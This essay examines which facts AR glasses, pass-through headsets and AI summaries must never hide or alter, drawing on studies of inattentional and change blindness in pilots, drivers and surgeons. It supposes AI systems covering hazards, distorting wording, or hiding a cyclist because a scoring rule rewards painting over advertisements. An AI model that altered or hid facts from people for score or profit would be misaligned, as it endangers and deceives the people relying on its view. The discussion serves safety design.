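# Specifying which facts an AI that filters or augments human vision must never alter or hide

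## How AI comes between people and what they see

A perception-mediating system selects, changes or adds to what a person sees before the person sees it. Examples include augmented-reality glasses that draw directions or labels over the street, headsets that show the street as camera video, windshield displays, electronic charts on a ship's bridge, and AI summaries shown in place of a long email thread. The raw view is what the person would see or read without the system.

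People usually use these systems to change what they see. A traveller who cannot read Japanese, for example, wants a sign to appear in English. But the same software can mistranslate the sign or cover the car next to it, and the traveller may have nothing to compare the result with. This risk is the reason for protected facts, which are facts about the world or the system itself that the system may not alter, hide or drown out. An approaching car is an obvious candidate, and the fact that the system has just removed something may be another.

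A pedestrian in a foreign city wears glasses that show the street as live video. The glasses hide advertisements, translate signs and mark the way to a hotel with a line on the pavement. A cyclist 18 metres away is coming from the left at five metres a second, so the two will meet in a little under four seconds. The glasses are imaginary, although each of their functions exists separately. Present-day headsets should not be used this way, and Apple tells Vision Pro owners never to use the device in situations that require attention to safety.

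### From the camera to the eye

Light from the cyclist first reaches a camera. Apple (2025) says the current Vision Pro processes input from 12 cameras, five sensors and six microphones and sends new images to the displays within 12 milliseconds. The cyclist moves six centimetres in that time, so delay is a small part of the problem. Sensing limits every later step, because the system gets no data about a cyclist who is outside the cameras' field of view or lost in glare.

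The next step is recognition, in which a component called a recogniser detects objects such as people or signs in sensor data. The glasses need a recogniser for most of what they do, because they must find an advertisement before they can hide it, or a sign before they can translate it. They can show the cyclist without one, since plain video includes everything in front of the lens, whether or not the software can identify it. But a safety rule such as "always show people" or "warn about obstacles" can only act on what the recogniser finds, and recognisers miss things. Apple warns that the Vision Pro may not detect glass, mirrors or stairways, and that it can detect objects only at eye level.

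An app, or an AI model working on the wearer's behalf, selects which things to label, translate, emphasise or drop. Roesner and Kohno (2021), in *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality*, review ten years of research into this step. They describe a system in which sensors pass raw input to apps, the apps create virtual content, and the platform (the operating system) delivers that content to the user. They treat the apps as untrusted, meaning possibly buggy or malicious, and the platform as trusted. This division is reasonable for security, but it leaves the wearer dependent on whoever owns the platform. They also expect that device makers, as well as app makers, may earn money by tracking users, placing virtual advertisements in the physical world and steering people towards particular shops.

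In the last step, rendering, the software draws the chosen content, lines it up with the scene and sends the result to the display. According to Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026), the company's new glasses use one processor for computer vision and another for apps, and take 7 milliseconds to update the image when the wearer's head moves. Rendering is also the last chance to stop a bad frame. Arya, a research prototype that Roesner and Kohno helped to build, applies its rules at this stage to the content apps submit for display.

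### What can happen to a fact on the way

A system can interfere with a fact in at least six ways. Each has a counterpart in text.

| What the system does | In the pedestrian's glasses | In an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the fact | The route line runs across the cyclist | The summary panel fills the screen and pushes the original message out of sight |
| Removes it | The cyclist vanishes along with the poster behind | One sentence about a product recall drops out |
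| Changes its appearance or wording | "Give way to cyclists" becomes "Cyclists give way" | "May cause harm" becomes "causes harm" |
| Adds a false one | Empty pavement appears where a billboard stands | A deadline appears that nobody set |
| Ranks it low | A collision warning waits behind two restaurant tips | The recall comes last in a list of ten |
| Surrounds it with distractions | The cyclist is visible among arrows, labels and star ratings | The recall is there, among forty trivial points |

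A bug, a commercial decision or a well-meant guess can produce the same altered image as bad intent. Roesner and Kohno warn that buggy apps, as well as malicious ones, might obscure traffic signs or cars, or cover another app's content to hide it or change its meaning.

*Beyond the 1D Reality-Virtuality Continuum* (Saminathan, 2026) places seven kinds of display on two axes, one running from real to virtual and the other from adding information to subtracting it. It classes augmented reality as addition and diminished reality, which removes or tones down real objects in the displayed view, as subtraction. Saminathan based these placements on personal experience, without a user study, so the scheme is more useful as vocabulary than as evidence.

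Adding something to a person's view can also hide part of it, as when a route line covers a cyclist. Removing an object, in turn, means adding something in its place. *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (Fane, 2025) describes a system for mixed-reality meetings in which remote participants can see into the headset wearer's room. The wearer selects private objects, one neural network detects and outlines them, and a second fills the gaps with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. The objects disappear from the other participants' view but not from the wearer's. The system ran at more than 20 frames a second at 720p. It would need to run faster in the pedestrian's glasses, since the Vision Pro can refresh its displays up to 120 times a second. Fane built the system for a bachelor's degree, which suggests how accessible the technique has become.

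When software removes an object from view, the background it paints in is a guess. Fane points out that even a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room may contain no data on what lies behind a given object. That hardly matters in a living room, but it does on the street. A pedestrian who sees a billboard knows that it blocks the view and takes care at the corner. If the glasses replace the billboard with a convincing image of empty pavement, the pedestrian seems to see that nobody is there, even though someone could be.

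It therefore seems better to define a protected fact by what reaches the person than by what the software does. Low ranking and distraction remain awkward cases even under that definition. In both, the fact is displayed correctly and nothing covers it, so a rule that only forbids hiding would allow both. Yet people can miss hazards in plain view when their attention is elsewhere.

### Clear glass, camera video and summaries

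How much an AI system can alter or hide depends on what the person would see if it did nothing. With Snap's glasses, called Specs, the wearer looks through a waveguide, a transparent plate that carries light from a tiny projector to the eye. The world stays visible behind the overlay, and the wearer can still see it if the software crashes. Because the display adds light to the scene, it can put something bright in front of a cyclist, but it cannot remove the cyclist and show the road behind. The lenses can also tint to darken the whole view, which Snap says takes about ten seconds.

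A pass-through headset shows the wearer their surroundings on a screen. According to MacRumors' *Apple Vision Pro*, the headset is not see-through, and everything the wearer sees is digital. Even their own living room reaches the eye as processed camera video. Such a device can therefore interfere in all six ways, including clean removal. When Apple's virtual landscapes are running, the wearer can turn a dial to set how much of the real surroundings shows through, but this changes only the amount of camera video, not what the software may have done to it.

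Someone reading a text summary, like someone wearing a pass-through headset, receives only the system's version. The reader can usually open the original without hurry, while the pedestrian has only four seconds. But omissions are harder to notice in a summary. A wearer would know that a headset was broken if it dropped nine-tenths of the street, whereas a summary can drop nine-tenths of a document and still work as intended, so a missing sentence doesn't indicate an error.

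Glasses without a display belong somewhere between these types. The wearer sees the scene directly and hears an AI model's description of it. The description can be wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't remove anything from the wearer's view.

### What people use in late 2026

Models without a display made up 96% of AI glasses shipments in the first half of 2026, and Meta accounted for 94% of those, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). Shipments of glasses with a display grew by 449% over the year, from a small base, with the Chinese maker Rokid slightly ahead of Meta. Estimates of growth across the whole market vary widely. Counterpoint puts growth in AI glasses at 263% for the half-year, while the International Data Corporation puts growth in smart glasses at 54% for the second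 quarter.

Few devices can alter a view yet, and their owners do not always find much use for them. Sutrich (2026), in *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them*, found Meta's first consumer display glasses brilliant but thought there was too little to do with them. Snap has only just begun shipping its $2,195 Specs to customers who preordered, and new orders should ship in early 2027, according to GadgetBond's *Snap begins shipping $2,195 SPECS AR glasses* (2026). Headsets are also getting lighter. Horaczek (2026), in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses will weigh less than a stick of butter*, describes a 100-gram device, due in 2027, that saves weight by moving the processor, battery and storage into a pocket-sized puck.

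Google's smart glasses, developed with Samsung and two eyewear brands, go on sale on December 10, 2026. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026), written for Google, lists face redaction among their protections. According to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story carried by KSL, when the wearer uses the camera to ask Gemini, Google's AI model, a question, the glasses redact the faces of nearby people before sending it the image. The wearer still sees everyone's faces, and saved photos and videos keep them, so the feature is not diminished reality. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the redaction is so far a design intention, and advises readers to test it before allowing the glasses into a room with sensitive material on display.

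The feature can still affect what the wearer learns. If our pedestrian asked Gemini whether the cyclist was looking their way, the model would have no face to judge by. This loss is deliberate and probably sensible, because it protects bystanders. But it happens before the image reaches the model, so someone checking only the final output of such a system could not tell that a fact was missing.

### What "invariant" means

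An invariant, a term from mathematics and programming, is a condition that must always hold, whatever else the system does. One example could be "An approaching cyclist stays visible." An invariant differs from a preference, which a user may set either way, and from a trade-off, in which enough of one good thing makes up for the loss of another.

Suppose the software scores every frame it might display, giving ten points if an approaching hazard is visible and one point for each advertisement it hides. A cyclist approaches in front of a wall with eleven posters, and the software can either paint over the whole wall, cyclist included, or leave it alone. Painting over the wall earns eleven points and leaving it earns ten, so the software hides the cyclist. If a visible hazard were worth a hundred points, the software would still hide the cyclist when the wall had 101 posters. With an invariant,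 the software first discards every frame in which the cyclist is not visible, then chooses the highest-scoring frame that remains, even if that leaves the posters visible.

The words "at every moment" matter as much as "whatever else". A system that kept cyclists visible for 99.9% of an hour's walk would have an excellent average, but it could still hide this cyclist for 3.6 seconds, the time the cyclist needs to cover the 18 metres.

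The Vision Pro has something close to both a preference and an invariant. While the wearer is inside a virtual landscape, the headset lets people nearby show through by default, but the wearer can turn this off, so it is a preference. The headset also reveals some objects in front of the wearer, such as walls, and brings back the surroundings when the wearer approaches an object faster than a brisk walk. No setting changes or disables this behaviour, so it looks much more like an invariant. But the software can only guarantee that it will reveal objects it detects, and it may not detect glass, so the wearer could walk into a glass door even when the software follows the rule.

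## How overlays and clutter make people miss what is in view

Even if the glasses keep the cyclist in full view, a pedestrian reading a restaurant review displayed nearby can step into the cyclist's path. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1970s, at first with films of ball games and later with pilots, drivers and surgeons.

### Looking without noticing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video of two teams passing balls and count one team's passes. About half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

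*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) counts a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was fully visible and entirely unexpected, and the viewer's task did not depend on finding it. People who know that something may appear keep some attention free for it, so if they miss it, the cause is divided attention. Many experiments on displays don't meet this standard because the researchers told participants what to look for.

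Attention capture happens when a display element draws attention away from the rest of the scene. It can lead to inattentional blindness, or just to noticing something late. (Change blindness, the failure to notice that something has changed, is a separate problem.)

Whether people notice an object depends heavily on how busy they are and what they expect. Sun, Wu and Spence (2015), in *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention*, flashed black spots on a screen for about an eighth of a second and asked 45 students to count them. After several rounds, an outlined square appeared among the spots without warning. The square was noticed by 7 of 15 students when there were two spots, 4 of 15 when there were five, and 1 of 15 when there were eight.

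The students then did nearly 500 more rounds, knowing that a square might appear. One appeared about once in 13 rounds, and they reported it 93% of the time. Even with many spots to count, the rate stayed above 80%. Practice probably helped, but expectation seems to account for most of the improvement.

The square also reduced counting accuracy from 76% to 72% and increased the average answer time from 0.9 to 1.3 seconds. A warning can therefore interfere with what the person was doing even when they see it, because it takes some of their attention.

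### Pilots and the aircraft on the runway

A head-up display reflects flight data off a glass plate in front of the pilot, who can read the data while looking out of the window. In the NASA study *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980), eight airline pilots flew landing approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, 18 with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. During the experiment an aircraft unexpectedly blocked the runway. The pilots took 4.13 seconds on average to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the aircraft while using the display. Yet in all conditions the pilots kept to the flight path better with the display.

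This result is famous but weak. An experimenter had pointed out the aircraft to two of the pilots, according to *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention* (Long, 1994), a master's thesis supervised by the psychologist Christopher Wickens. That left six usable trials, four with the head-up display and two without. The two sets of instruments also differed in more than position. Late in the approach, the head-up display gave the most accurate guidance available, whereas pilots with conventional instruments got better guidance from the view outside, so they had a reason to look at the runway sooner.

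Long removed these differences by showing 32 pilots identical symbols at the same optical distance, either on top of the outside scene or 13 degrees below it. Each pilot flew 36 simulated approaches in poor visibility, including practice, and on the last one an airliner taxied onto the runway. Long discarded seven pilots' results for that trial because one had taken part in a similar experiment and six said they had deliberately waited to see whether the airliner would take off. Among the other 25, pilots who saw the symbols on top of the scene responded significantly later than those who saw them below it. Wickens and Long reported the same finding in a 1995 journal article.

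Twenty-five responses is a small sample, but it is hard to collect more. A pilot who has seen one airliner on the runway will look out for the next, so each participant can provide only one response to a truly unexpected event.

Long takes one explanation from earlier work. Pilots who read instruments low in the cockpit know they can't see the runway, so they regularly look up to check it. With a head-up display, their eyes already point at the runway, and nothing prompts them to shift their attention from the symbols to the scene. Some evidence suggests that the two are hard to take in together. *Modelling Attentional Effects with Head-Up Displays* (McCann, Lynch and colleagues, 1993) describes earlier NASA work in which people responded more slowly when they had to combine information from the display and the world than when everything they needed was in one or the other.

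Head-up displays do help pilots notice things they expect. In Long's experiment, pilots with head-up symbols tended to report the runway sooner as they came out of the cloud, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Allocation of Attention with Head-Up Displays*, an aviation research report, cites several studies that found similar benefits for expected events. A company that tested an overlay only with hazards its testers expected could therefore conclude that the overlay made people safer, and miss how it affected their ability to notice anything unexpected.

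There is also evidence against the whole concern. Long cites Richard Newman, whose company tested a head-up display in a real aircraft for the US aviation regulator. Pilots sat side by side in pairs, and only one in each pair had the display. Newman said the pilots with the display noticed runway obstacles faster than their partners, but the details were proprietary and Long couldn't check them. Long suggests that simulators may exaggerate the problem, since both the symbols and the scene are computer graphics and pilots may struggle to tell them apart. In a real cockpit, glowing symbols look nothing like a runway. If he is right, clear glasses should be safer than the simulator results imply. A pass-through headset may be closer to the simulator, because its wearer sees the street and the overlay on the same screen.

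### Drivers reading messages on the windshield

de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, moved the question from the simulator to a real car. Their 24 drivers, aged 23 on average, followed another car at 56 kilometres an hour around a closed test road in Virginia with no other traffic. A head-up display showed text messages that appeared to float about three metres from the driver's eyes. The drivers read these aloud, one after another, and called out whenever they saw one of three things:

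- the lead car's third brake light, which came on for about two seconds
- a child-sized mannequin, 1.2 metres tall, beside the road
- a grey wooden target, 18 centimetres square, in the same position as the mannequin.

The messages were one, two or three lines long, and some stretches had no text. Each of these four conditions included 144 chances to detect something. The drivers missed 42 of the 576 total chances and responded late to 18.

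| Text on the display | Missed | Late | Missed or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3% |
| One line | 9 | 5 | 10% |
| Two lines | 14 | 5 | 13% |
| Three lines | 15 | 7 | 15% |

The odds of detecting something in time were about three times as high with no text as with one line, and more than five times as high as with three lines. These estimates are imprecise, and the true ratio for one line could plausibly be anywhere from just over one to nearly nine. The differences between one, two and three lines were not statistically significant, so the study is good evidence that reading text on the windshield is harmful, but much weaker evidence that shorter text is safer.

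Text also shortened the distance at which drivers detected things, from 46 metres without text to 35 metres with three lines. At the speed they were driving, they would cover those 11 metres in about 0.7 seconds. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard could calculate distances for only 297 events because of sun glare, poor sound and other problems.

No driver missed the child mannequin completely. The brake light accounted for 35 of the 60 failures, although it made up only a third of the events. This surprised the researchers, who had expected drivers to miss more at the side of the road. Overlays could make it hardest to notice whatever is directly behind them. But drivers also had less time to see the brake light, which went off after two seconds, while the mannequin stayed in view until the car passed it.

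An eye tracker recorded where the drivers were looking and provided usable data for 38 of the 42 misses. In 33 of those, the driver's gaze had landed on the object. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard count these 33 as inattentional blindness. However, 29 of them involved the brake light, which was behind the text. The eye tracker couldn't measure whether a driver was focusing on the text or on the car beyond it, so some of these drivers may have been reading.

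The drivers stayed in their lanes throughout, and only 8% said they had rarely been aware of the lead car when its lights came on. An evaluation based on steering or questionnaires would therefore have missed most of the problem. Still, 80% of the drivers said they wouldn't consider the display safe to use while driving.

The design could have biased the results in either direction. These drivers knew what to look for, and people who don't would presumably miss more. But they read messages continuously, which few people would do on an ordinary drive. The display was probably new to many of them, and experience may reduce the effect.

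### Surgeons using image guidance

Surgical guidance systems draw hidden anatomy, such as arteries, over the surgeon's view of the patient. Hults and colleagues found four experiments on what surgeons miss when they use these systems.

In 2013, Dixon and colleagues asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. The model contained a loose screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, a critical complication. The researchers told participants about neither. With an ordinary camera image, 12 of 17 participants noticed at least one of the two. With the outlines of arteries and nerves added to the image, only 1 of 15 did, even though this group steered more accurately.

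Only one group in that comparison had guidance, so it can't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of placing it over the image. To separate the two, Dixon and colleagues later gave 50 people the same guidance, either on the camera image or on a second screen. Eight of the 25 people with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 15 of the 25 with the second screen. Almost nobody in either group noticed the problem with the nerve.

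The other two experiments suggest that the overlay itself matters less. Marcus and colleagues hid a surgical clip in a model head and tested 50 medical students and junior doctors in groups of ten. Nine of the ten without guidance noticed the clip, compared with four of the ten whose guidance was on a separate screen and two to four of the ten using each of three kinds of overlay. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed surgeons a video of an operation and found that an overlay had no meaningful effect on whether they noticed a stray swab. About a quarter noticed it, with or without the overlay. How busy they were did matter. Only 3 of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched.

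These results suggest that guidance makes people miss things mainly because it gives them more to do, and that drawing it over the scene may make this worse. That fits the counting experiment, in which the same square became harder to notice as the number of spots rose. But the groups were small, and three of the four experiments contained two hidden objects, so anyone who noticed one had a reason to look for the other. Hults and colleagues also criticise several of the papers for not explaining what counted as noticing.

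Making a fact larger, or relying on trained users, may not prevent people from missing it. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and 20 of 24 missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. More than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Hults and colleagues also cite an analysis of 74 samples, which found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing the unexpected. If that is right, an employer can't prevent these misses by selecting more attentive staff.

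### Words that people tried to ignore

In *Through the Google Glass*, Lewis and Neider (2016) tested whether people can ignore an overlay when something more important is happening. They used Google's early smart glasses, which have a small display near one eye. Across five experiments, more than 350 students searched for a letter T among dozens of Ls on a computer screen as their main task. In some conditions, a single word appeared on the glasses for two seconds during each search.

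Searching took 5.4 seconds on average without the glasses and 5.5 seconds with the glasses on but blank. It took 5.8 seconds when a word appeared, even though the researchers had told this group to ignore the words. Afterwards the students recognised the words more often than chance, so they had been reading them. The delay persisted when the word appeared slightly before or after the search began. It also persisted when the word replaced a row of symbols already on the display, so the sudden appearance of something new can't fully explain it.

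The words slowed the students down but didn't make them less accurate, so these experiments show a delay rather than a failure to notice. Lewis and Neider put the typical delay at around half a second, in which time the cyclist from the previous section travels two and a half metres. Searching for letters at a desk, with no hazards to deal with, is very different from crossing a road. Still, the result casts doubt on a common defence of overlays, that users can disregard whatever they don't need.

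### What highlighting does to everything else

Marking important facts can help people notice them. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes drawn around pedestrians or braking cars made drivers less likely to miss them. But marking some things can also make people less likely to notice others.

Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets in images of terrain, using a display that cued some of the targets. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People were better at noticing an unexpected target near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. This is a problem for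 designers because users have less reason to check the rest of the scene as a recogniser improves, and they may become worse at catching the few things it still misses.

More recent work supports the main finding, with some complications. Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, built a video game in which players watched a scene and clicked on threats. The game marked the common threats but never the rare ones. In the first experiment, where rare threats appeared repeatedly, the marks helped players detect common threats, and players showed only a trend towards missing more of the rare ones. In the second, each player met a single rare threat, and players with marks missed it more often than players without. A third experiment, in virtual reality, gave similar results for useful marks. Uninformative marks also worsened performance in the second experiment, but in the third,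 players who saw them performed much like players with no marks.

Whether marking helps overall depends on how many cyclists the recogniser misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pedestrians notice 90% of cyclists unaided. The glasses mark 95% of cyclists, and pedestrians notice 99% of the marked cyclists but only 60% of the unmarked ones. Out of 1,000 cyclists, pedestrians would notice about 970, up from 900. But the 50 cyclists the recogniser missed would each have a 40% chance of going unnoticed, up from 10%. If the recogniser found only 70% of cyclists, pedestrians would notice about 873, fewer than the 900 they would notice without the marks.

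### Measuring clutter

Clutter means so many display elements, or such badly arranged ones, that finding what matters becomes harder. This definition depends on a task, so the most direct way to measure clutter is to time people doing that task. Lewis and Neider's experiments timed people searching for a T among Ls. When the T looked much like the Ls, each additional letter added about 21 milliseconds to the search, so going from 50 letters to 80 added around 0.6 seconds. When the T was red, each letter added less than 2 milliseconds, and the same increase added about 0.05 seconds. The number of items on a display is therefore a poor measure of clutter by itself, and whether the important item looks different from the rest matters more.

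Timing people is slow, and software can't do it for every frame. The vision researcher Ruth Rosenholtz and her colleagues developed a measure called feature congestion, which a computer can calculate from the image alone. Its basic idea is that a display is cluttered when it would be hard to add a new item that stands out. For a single feature, such as brightness, the calculation is simple:

distinctness = (difference between the item and the local average) ÷ (local standard deviation)

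The standard deviation describes how much the surroundings vary. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, and the area around a warning has an average brightness of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A warning with a brightness of 70 is four standard deviations above the average and stands out. If someone adds bright and dark labels until the standard deviation reaches 20, the same warning is one standard deviation above the average. To stand out as it did before, it would need a brightness of 130, which the display can't produce.

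Feature congestion applies this idea to colour, contrast and the orientation of edges. For a feature with several dimensions, such as colour, it plots each point in the image by its value on each dimension. The more varied a region is, the more widely its cloud of points spreads. A larger cloud leaves less room for something that looks different, so the measure treats the cloud's volume as the amount of clutter. That volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

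By this measure, twenty grey labels in one style may produce less congestion than eight in different colours. The measure also suggests reserving a colour for protected facts, since a colour that appears nowhere else on the display will stand out. This works less well with glasses, because a colour reserved on the display, such as red, can still appear in the street behind it.

Feature congestion can't predict what a person will notice, because it is calculated only from the image. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, students almost always reported the square when they knew one might appear, and mostly missed it when they didn't. The displays were essentially the same, so any measure based on the image would give them the same score. A low score is still useful evidence that a fact is easy to find for someone looking for it.

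Long's experiment also shows how an overlay and its background can combine to create clutter. While the aircraft was in cloud, pilots followed the flight path more accurately with the symbols in the head-up position. Once the runway came into view behind the symbols, this advantage disappeared for pilots guided by crossed needles, which didn't line up with anything outside, but remained for pilots guided by an outline of the runway that lay over the real one and moved with it. An arrow that stays fixed to the pavement may therefore interfere less than one that floats in the middle of the view.

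### What removing clutter gains

Another approach, diminished reality, removes distracting objects from view. *FocusAdapt* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the potential benefit with 24 people, who arranged a room and assembled blocks. At first, each task involved either many irrelevant objects (16 in the room and 13 among the blocks) or none. In a later session, the researchers removed only the five irrelevant objects that each participant had looked at most.

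Removing everything irrelevant made the tasks faster and less mentally demanding. Removing just five irrelevant objects also did both, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it reduced mental effort as effectively as removing them all. If so, a system could get much of the benefit while deleting far less. But partial removal always came last, after participants had done each task twice, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Eye tracking also showed that participants spent a larger share of their time looking at relevant objects in four parts of the tasks with full removal, but in only one with partial removal.

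These results come from a study that Zhang and colleagues ran before they built the FocusAdapt prototype. FocusAdapt scores each object on how much attention it is likely to attract and how relevant it is to the current task, then removes objects that score high on attention and low on relevance. Much of the processing happens in advance, so the prototype only simulates a real-time system.

The removal rule makes sense for assembling blocks, but it would be dangerous on a street. A cyclist coming from the left is eye-catching and has nothing to do with finding a hotel, so the rule would remove the cyclist from view. Unexpected hazards will often fit this description. Zhang and colleagues found that the removal saved people time and effort, but they didn't test whether people missed anything important afterward.

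### Why the protected set has to be small

A system can protect a fact by leaving it alone or by displaying something extra. Glasses that avoid drawing over cyclists make no new demand on the wearer's attention. But if they put a permanent label on every cyclist, kerb, traffic light and removed advertisement, the labels draw attention away from each other and from everything unlabelled. Designers should therefore leave facts alone by default and add something only when a person would probably miss the fact otherwise.

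The experiments don't establish a maximum number of labels. In the driving study, the clearest difference was between no text and some text, so even the first item needs a good reason to be there. We don't know whether a fifth item does as much harm as the first. That probably depends on how similar the items look and how busy the person is.

Another reason to keep the list short is that no protected fact may cover or distract from another, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the list. With 5 protected facts in view, there are 10 pairs that could conflict, and with 20 there are 190. At some point the system can't satisfy every requirement, and the software or its designer has to decide which fact to make less visible.

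People should be more likely to notice the marks that remain on the list if they are told in advance what each one looks like and means. Even so, students who knew exactly what might appear missed the square about 7% of the time, in a quiet laboratory with nothing else to watch for.

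## Why people do not notice when their view has been changed

Wearers of smart glasses may not notice when the glasses hide something they shouldn't, so the maker can't rely on them to switch off the feature and complain. People who are busy miss things in plain view, and even people who are looking carefully often miss changes. This failure to notice changes, called change blindness, can affect people who know that a change is coming and are searching for it.

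### How a change escapes notice

When something appears, vanishes or moves, it produces a brief signal of motion that draws attention to that spot. If something interrupts the view at the same moment, the signal gets lost. The viewer can then find the change only by comparing what is there now with their memory of what was there before.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, measured how much an interruption affects whether people notice a change. They took 48 photographs of real scenes and made a copy of each in which one object had changed colour, moved or disappeared. The two versions alternated on a screen until the viewer identified the difference or a minute passed. Each experiment had ten participants, who knew what kinds of change to expect.

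When one version of a picture directly replaced the other, people found the change in 0.9 seconds on average. When a blank grey screen appeared between the two versions for 80 milliseconds, they took 4.7 seconds to find changes to the main subjects and 10.9 seconds to find changes to the background, even though the background changes covered a slightly larger area. Some changes took more than 50 seconds to find, although they were obvious once people had seen them.

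Showing each picture for longer made no significant difference. Naming the changing object beforehand made the search much faster, so the object must have been visible all along. Rensink and colleagues conclude that people notice a change in an object only when they focus their attention on it. The rest of the scene leaves a faint trace in memory, which the next image overwrites.

In earlier experiments, people performed as if they were monitoring four or five items chosen at random. On a street with 50 things that could change, someone monitoring five at random would catch one change in ten.

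Many things interrupt everyday vision. The image on the retina blurs whenever the eyes jump from one point to another, and it disappears during a blink. A passing lorry or a glance at the kerb also interrupts the view. Some changes go unnoticed even without an interruption, because they happen too gradually to produce a noticeable signal. If the pedestrian's glasses slowly faded out a billboard, the change might attract less attention than if they deleted it at once.

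An overlay can also be the interruption. Kitamura, Kinosada and Shinohara (2019) had 36 students look for changes between photographs that alternated once a second (*Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality*). For one group, a translucent grey rectangle covered the picture for a quarter of a second at each change. A second group saw the rectangle with the right eye only, and a third didn't see it at all.

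Students who saw the rectangle with both eyes needed significantly more alternations to find the change than students who saw no rectangle, about 4.2 when the rectangle was bright and 3.1 when it was dim. Students who saw it with one eye did about as well as those who never saw it, probably because the other eye still picked up the motion signal. Each group had only 12 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

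Glasses with a display for one eye may stop an overlay from masking changes, but the overlay can still distract, as the words on Google's early glasses did. Kitamura and colleagues point out that their rectangle, by contrast, was plain, still and meaningless, and that the students could ignore it.

### A different man asking for directions

Flickering photographs are artificial, and people might notice changes more easily in someone standing in front of them. Simons and Levin tested this on a university campus in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998). A man with a map asked a pedestrian for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carried a door between them, blocking the pedestrian's view for about a second. Behind the door, the man with the map swapped places with one of the carriers, who went on asking for directions. The two men wore different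 clothes, had different voices, and differed in height by about five centimetres.

Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change. All seven were students of about the same age as the two men, and those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that the older pedestrians had registered "a student" and paid little attention to which one. To test this, they dressed the same two men as construction workers and repeated the experiment with 12 students. Only four clearly noticed the change. Three others first said they had seen nothing unusual. When asked directly, they claimed to have noticed, but they couldn't describe any difference between the men.

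The groups were tiny, and the explanation was based partly on who had failed to notice the change in the first experiment. But the explanation fits the photograph results, since in both cases people seem to remember the gist of a scene and lose the details. If so, an alteration that preserves the gist would be especially hard to notice. For example, a pedestrian may remember passing a road sign but not whether the number on it was 30 or 50.

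### Why people expect to notice

Most people don't know how easily they miss changes in what they see. In 2000, Daniel Levin and colleagues described several changes from earlier experiments and asked people whether they would notice them. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that participants predicted, on average, that they would detect 83% of changes that only 11% of people had detected in those experiments. This overconfidence is usually called change blindness blindness.

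The comparison is a little unfair, because people predicting their performance already know what the change is. But customers watching a demonstration of an altered view also know, as do people surveyed about whether such alterations would bother them, so asking people whether they would notice is a poor way to find out.

Beck and colleagues also tested how intention affects whether people notice changes. They showed students pictures of 4 to 11 objects and swapped one object during a fifth-of-a-second blank. One group knew that changes would occur, while the other was looking for a pair of spectacles. The students looking for spectacles missed more changes, and the gap between the groups was widest for the most crowded pictures. Other students, who only predicted their performance, expected to do equally well in both situations. Their predictions became less inaccurate when the researchers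 emphasised the difference between the two tasks.

Like the students looking for spectacles, the pedestrian is busy searching for something, in this case a hotel on a crowded street. Checking whether the glasses have altered the view would be a second task.

Some evidence suggests that experience does not correct people's overconfidence in their ability to notice changes. *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception* (Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust, 2011) cites an experiment in which people overestimated their ability even after doing the task themselves. In the paper's own study, 40 students searched for changes and then estimated how long each change had been on the screen before they found it. The researchers gave some students feedback that overstated their performance and others feedback that understated it, and this shifted how the students judged themselves.

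Wearers also get lopsided feedback, because they know about every alteration they catch, but when they miss one, nothing seems to have happened. Months of use could therefore make them more confident without making them better at noticing alterations. Even learning about a miss may not help much. In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, people who had caught one change and people who had missed it did not differ significantly in how often they thought others would detect a different one.

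People do better when watching for changes is their main task. Observers in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* caught about 75% of changes, and their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well. They were also less confident when nothing had changed than when something had, which suggests they partly understood how easily they could miss a change. Their detection rate was much better than 11%, but they were monitoring continuously and still missed a quarter of the changes.

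### Moving doors and replaced rooms

Headset software can make changes that would be impossible in a real building. In the 2011 paper *Leveraging Change Blindness for Redirection in Virtual Environments*, Suma, Clark and colleagues had people explore a virtual office building with 12 rooms while walking around a real space about 4.3 metres square. In each room, participants switched on a computer screen at a desk. While they faced the screen, the software moved the door behind them and the corridor outside, so that when they left the room they walked back into the same small space. Each participant went through 12 of these changes in about five minutes.

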